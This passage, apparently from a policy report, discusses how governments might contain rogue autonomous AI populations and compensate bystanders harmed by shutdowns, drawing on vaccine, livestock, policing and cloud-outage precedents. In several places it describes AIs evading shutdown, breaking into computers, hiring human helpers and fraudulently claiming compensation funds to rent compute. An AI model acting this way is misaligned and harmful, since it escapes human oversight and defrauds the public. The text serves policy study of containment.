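One contributor replied that such AIs would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to shut them down. A population that spent millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation. The authorities would have many ways to detect and suppress it, and it would become easier to find as it grew. It would also have to keep up with the leading AI companies while using far less computing power.

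Another contributor doubted that people would bother to remove rogue AIs. The contributor knew of no law in any country that banned an autonomous AI from existing if it otherwise obeyed the law. Removing every copy would require dozens of governments to cooperate, or secret operations on foreign computers. The public might not care, since many people dislike the heads of technology companies and use their products anyway. If the AIs behaved like thousands of small businesses, anyone who called for their removal would be asked for evidence of harm and would have mostly theory to offer.

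This contributor nevertheless put the chance of a very cautious response, including hunting down all autonomous AIs, at about 60%, and thought the arguments could not justify more than 70%. The figure is one person's informal guess, made two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack doesn't settle the matter, because its victim announced it publicly and the contributor's concern was about AIs that cause no serious harm.

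The two contributors may both be right, since they had different populations in mind. The police could break up a rogue AI that steals millions of dollars and ignore one that sells translations. The contributors disagree more deeply about whether ignoring the second kind would be a mistake. The first thought that even a permanent nuisance population that killed some people would do very little harm compared with the benefits of AI. If so, leaving it alone might be reasonable given the costs. Segerie feared that such a population would adapt and eventually become much more dangerous, in which case tolerating it early would be an under-response.

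Someone else in the debate suggested that competition could limit a rogue population without any decision by officials. Companies may eventually run lawful AI services that largely manage their own expansion. Those services would push prices down until a rogue AI could no longer earn enough to rent its computers. This wouldn't stop an AI that broke into computers instead of renting them, but the break-ins would give the authorities a reason to act.

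### Does preparation make officials bolder?

Gruetzemacher claims that officials will authorise a shutdown more readily if the country can withstand it. This claim is untested, and the paper offers no experiment, exercise or historical comparison to support it.

Part of it follows from the rule for when to contain. Suppose a regional shutdown would avert an expected $6 billion of harm, and preparation cuts its cost from $8 billion to $4 billion. An official who weighs every dollar equally would reject the shutdown without the preparation but approve it with the preparation.

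But food reserves and backup power would also protect people if the AI attacked the power grid. If, as a result, the shutdown could prevent only $3 billion of harm, the official should still refuse. The country would lose less whatever she decided, but she would be no more willing to act. Preparation would also do little to change her mind if she mainly feared being blamed for an unnecessary shutdown, because she could still face an inquiry.

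Officials also have to know about the preparations and trust them. Gruetzemacher points out that no country has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe, and doubts that existing government plans could handle a nationwide crisis. RAND's participants were unsure what side effects their own measures would have, so reliable estimates of those effects might influence officials as much as new reserves would.

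Some evidence is consistent with the claim. All four RAND groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and ways to shut down only the most dangerous machines. In the DNSChanger case, American authorities gave victims a safe replacement service, then switched it off on the date the court had set. But asking for backups in an exercise is different from ordering a shutdown, and the authorities might have switched off the DNSChanger servers anyway.

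If the claim is true, officials who find shutdowns easier to authorise will also authorise more of them by mistake. Each mistake would do less harm than it does now, but the total harm could still rise if mistakes became common enough.

RAND could test the claim with its own exercise. Smith and colleagues suggest running a future version in which the US has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If every participant voted privately on a shutdown before the discussion, researchers could compare the votes with those from the ordinary version. They would need far more people than the first four runs had. With 25 participants in each version, they would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if support for a shutdown rose from 50% to about 85%.

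To test Gruetzemacher's claim, the scenario should change only how well people could live through the shutdown and leave the AI just as dangerous. If it also described better security that keeps the AI out of hospitals and power stations, a shutdown would be less necessary, and participants might vote against it for that reason.

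## Compensating people harmed by emergency containment

Compensation changes who bears the damage from a shutdown, whereas food reserves and backup power reduce the damage itself. In the cloud account example, 100,000 suspended holders lose $2,000 each, or $200 million in total. If the government repaid all of it from taxes, each of the country's 330 million people would pay about $0.61 and get protection worth an expected $1.80. Everyone, including the account holders, would come out about $1.20 ahead.

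Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising each dollar did 25 cents of damage this way, the country would lose another $50 million, or 15 cents a person. Everyone would still be better off. In Wilson's terms, both costs and benefits would now be diffuse, so no small group would have much reason to fight the suspension.

Some evidence from elections suggests that compensation reduces political backlash. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American areas that had lost jobs to foreign competition turned against President Bush in 2004, but less so where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. The areas with more approvals may also have differed in other ways.

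Offering payment can also make people less willing to accept a burden. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and 51% said yes. When the researchers added a generous yearly payment to the offer, only 25% did. The money may have looked like a bribe or replaced a sense of civic duty. Suspended customers differ because nobody asks for their consent and the payment only restores what they lost.

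### Vaccine injuries

Vaccination, like containment, protects many people but seriously harms a few. The United States has compensated the people harmed in three ways. The figures for the two current programmes are approximate and run to mid-2025 for routine vaccines and mid-2024 for emergency vaccines.

| Scheme | Deadline to claim | Speed | Decided claims that succeeded | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
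| Routine vaccines, since 1988 | Three years from first symptoms | Often several years | Almost half | Over $5 billion |
| Emergency vaccines and drugs, since 2010 | One year from treatment | Three-quarters of claims still undecided | 3% | About $6 million |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Two years | Some cases lasted into the 1980s | No comparable rate | About $90 million |

Much of the gap between the two current programmes comes from their rules. The programme for routine vaccines presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time. It also pays claimants' lawyers, usually even when the claim fails. The emergency programme, which covers Covid-19 vaccines, generally requires strong scientific evidence of causation and doesn't pay for lawyers or compensate for pain. But many of its claimants missed the deadline or sent no medical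 records, so its 97% rejection rate doesn't show how often it rejects valid claims.

In 1976, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers of the swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the government the defendant instead. More than 4,000 people filed claims. In 1978, the government stopped requiring people with Guillain-Barré syndrome to prove negligence, but they still had to prove that the vaccine caused their illness.

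Compensation for suspended accounts could be much faster, because causation is rarely in doubt. The cloud company records which accounts it suspended and for how long, so the main dispute would be over how much each customer lost.

### Animals destroyed to stop disease

Payments to farmers are a closer match, since farmers often know about an outbreak before officials do. The US Department of Agriculture pays for poultry it destroys to control bird flu, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money.

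The economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm studied 40 years of American payments for sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease. Farmers turned in more infected sheep when the payment was high relative to the market price of healthy ones. They may have reported more of their existing cases or done less to prevent new ones. The programme never eradicated scrapie. In 2006 the World Bank recommended paying 75–90% of an animal's market value in bird flu outbreaks, and never more than 100%, so that nobody could profit from infection.

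A similar payment could persuade small hosting firms to report a rogue AI instead of selling access to it, as someone does in the fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline*. Officials could pay such a firm for its lost equipment and working time, but not for the income the AI would have brought in.

### Homes wrecked by the police

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts have long made an exception for public necessity, as when officials blow up a house to stop a fire from spreading. The exception can leave a bystander to bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else.

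The case of Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, shows how slow and uncertain payment can be. In July 2020 an armed fugitive hid there with a teenage girl, whom he later released. Police fired tear gas into the house, broke down the garage door and drove an armoured vehicle over the fence. They found the man dead inside. Baker's insurer wouldn't pay for damage done by the government, and the city refused too. A jury awarded her about $60,000 in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, but in 2023 a federal appeals court overturned the award. It held that the Constitution requires no payment when officers need to destroy property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

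The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, although two justices wrote that the question was important and unsettled. In 2025, five years after the raid, the trial judge ruled that the Texas constitution still entitled Baker to the money.

Other courts have disagreed about who should pay. In 2019 a federal appeals court denied compensation to a Colorado family after police made their home uninhabitable while pursuing a shoplifter. The city had offered them $5,000. Minnesota's highest court had ruled for a homeowner in 1991, reasoning that the public should bear the cost of catching criminals.

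People whose accounts a government suspends might have a stronger argument than Baker against the necessity exception, since a 2% chance of future damage is hardly an imminent danger. But a judge might not consider access to a cloud account to be property, and account holders have no constitutional claim against a company that suspends accounts on its own initiative. A statute guaranteeing payment would be far more reliable than these lawsuits.

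Courts have defended the exception by arguing that liability makes officials hesitate. In 1788 a Pennsylvania judge repeated a story that the Lord Mayor of London let the fire of 1666 spread because he feared lawsuits over the houses he would have to pull down. Historians may doubt the story. It also concerns a mayor's personal liability, whereas a public fund could compensate owners without making any official pay.

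### What Fable 5 subscribers got back

When the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, most subscribers had little contractual right to a refund. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for customers outside Europe make payments non-refundable unless the law or another term provides otherwise, and exclude liability for suspending a service. They also cap the company's total liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

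Anthropic still offered some refunds. The Vietnamese outlet VTC News reported that customers received an email offering a prorated refund if they had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, Pacific time. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) cites a Forbes report that they had to cancel by 20 June, but warns that no Anthropic page confirmed the dates. Anthropic's general help page, *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*, doesn't mention the offer. On these terms, someone who bought a $20 monthly plan on 9 June and cancelled six days later would have got back about $16.

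According to VTC News, some American users said they had cancelled in time but received nothing, while EU customers had more success. These accounts came largely from online forums, so they can't show how many people in either place got their money.

EU customers had a legal advantage because they can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland allow the refund to be reduced for use. The 14 days don't restart when a customer changes plan, so someone who had subscribed in January and upgraded for Fable 5 couldn't rely on this right. But Anthropic also promises in these terms to refund the unused part of a subscription if a customer leaves after a material change to the service. In a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI makes a narrower promise to refund prepaid, unused services if it discontinues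 them.

Subscribers who stayed may have done better than those who took the refund. Their plans had originally included Fable 5 only until 23 June. After the model returned in July, Anthropic set a new end date of 7 July, then postponed it after complaints, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives the final date as 19 July. Subscribers therefore had about 22 days of included access instead of the planned 14. Some later received a $100 credit, mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, but that was for a pricing change, not the government's order.

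None of this covered lost work. Tech Jack Solutions points out that a refund on a $20 subscription doesn't help a team that built its work around the model, and that standard business contracts almost never cover a government-ordered suspension.

### Credits after an outage

Cloud companies usually compensate customers for outages with a discount on a later bill. After Office 365 failed for several hours in August 2011, Microsoft automatically took 25% off affected customers' monthly bills, according to *Microsoft Gives Office 365 Customers 25 Percent Credit for Outage* (Schwartz, 2011). Packt's *Understanding Microsoft 365 service-level agreements* explains that Microsoft promises 99.9% availability and normally requires customers who want a credit to submit a claim with details of the outage. Microsoft excludes free services and previews.

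Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* reports availability of 99.526% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 2013. That is about ten hours of downtime, but the figure did not oblige Microsoft to pay out, because credits depend on each customer's own downtime rather than the worldwide average.

Even a full month's credit covers little of the loss. If a suspended customer in the example pays $100 a month, the credit covers 5% of the $2,000. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

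### Designing a containment fund

A containment fund would have to pay bystanders quickly without making the people who decide on containment reluctant to act. If a cloud company had to pay its customers $200 million for suspending their accounts, it would have a strong reason to leave the rogue AI running.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI | Gains a reason to prevent escapes | May be bankrupt or impossible to identify |
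| Levy on the industry | Pays even if nobody finds the developer | Careful firms subsidise careless ones |
| Insurers | Can charge riskier firms more | May exclude such events, or fail when everyone claims at once |
| State | Can pay immediately and spread the loss | Developer has less reason to be careful |

A combination could avoid most of these problems. The state would pay first, recover the money from the developer if it had been negligent, and cover the rest from an industry levy. The US handles oil spills in roughly this way. A tax on oil supports a fund that pays victims when the polluter is unknown or doesn't pay, and the government then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Cloud infrastructure companies earned roughly $400 billion worldwide in 2025, so a 0.05% levy would raise about $200 million a year.

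The fund should cover lost income and the costs of moving to another service and recovering data. Lost sales are harder to deal with. If a suspended shop's customers buy from its competitor instead, the shop loses money but the country loses much less. Paying every such claim could cost more than the containment itself did, but refusing them all would give shop owners good reason to fight a suspension.

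A business can fail while it waits for compensation. If the $2,000 loss again builds up over 20 days, the fund could pay each verified customer $50 a day straight away, for a total of $100 million, and settle the rest after reviewing invoices and accounts. Early payments would also reduce the pressure to restore accounts before anyone had checked them for copies of the AI. Accepting the money shouldn't affect a customer's right to appeal.

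But the AI could also claim compensation. If it held 5,000 of the accounts and the fund checked nobody's identity, the first payments would give it up to $5 million, enough to rent many computers. American unemployment programs had weak checks during the pandemic, and the Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of the benefits paid.

The fund could limit payments to bank accounts that a verified person or company had held since before the incident. It would never pay in cloud credits, which an AI could spend directly on computing. Human helpers could still collect money for an AI, as Christina Chapman did for North Korean workers. Checking thousands of small claims perfectly would take too long, so the fund should focus mostly on large claims and on groups of accounts that share a payee.

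### Carelessness, lasting harm and easy shutdowns

Compensation can reward carelessness. By the end of 2024, bird flu had infected 67 American commercial poultry farms at least twice in the same outbreak, and the Department of Agriculture then required farms to pass a biosecurity audit before it would pay for further infections. Repeated infections don't prove negligence, since wild birds spread the virus. Still, a containment fund could set similar conditions, such as paying less to a business that kept no backups. Customers have little influence over whether an AI escapes, so developers and hosts should face stricter conditions.

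Compensation can't undo some losses, such as a death, though the $250,000 that the routine vaccine programme pays for one may help the family. If cutting a network could kill hospital patients, officials should keep the hospital connected or provide a substitute, even if that makes containment slower. Compensation also does little after the most drastic containment measures. If a national power shutdown hurts almost everyone, the same people have to finance the payments and receive them, and the payments can't relieve a shortage of food that was never produced.

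The most difficult objection is that compensation could make officials too willing to order shutdowns. Customer complaints are sometimes a sign that a measure is excessive. Fully compensated customers would have little reason to object to a shutdown even if the probability of serious harm were only 0.1%, and few taxpayers would notice a mistake that cost them about 50 cents each.

Economists have argued that making governments compensate the people they harm restrains them, because they otherwise ignore costs that fall on others. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson replied in 2000 that officials respond more to votes than to budgets, so compensation may remove the political pressure that would have restrained them. If he is right, an industry-financed fund would be especially risky, because the official's own agency would pay nothing.

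The agency that orders a suspension could therefore pay part of the compensation itself. A 10% share would be $20 million in the example, enough to encourage a careful estimate of the danger. An agency with a small budget might hesitate to act even when the danger was real, so its share would need a ceiling. Publishing the estimated harm alongside the full cost would help outsiders spot an excessive shutdown, though publication would have to wait if the details could help the AI escape.
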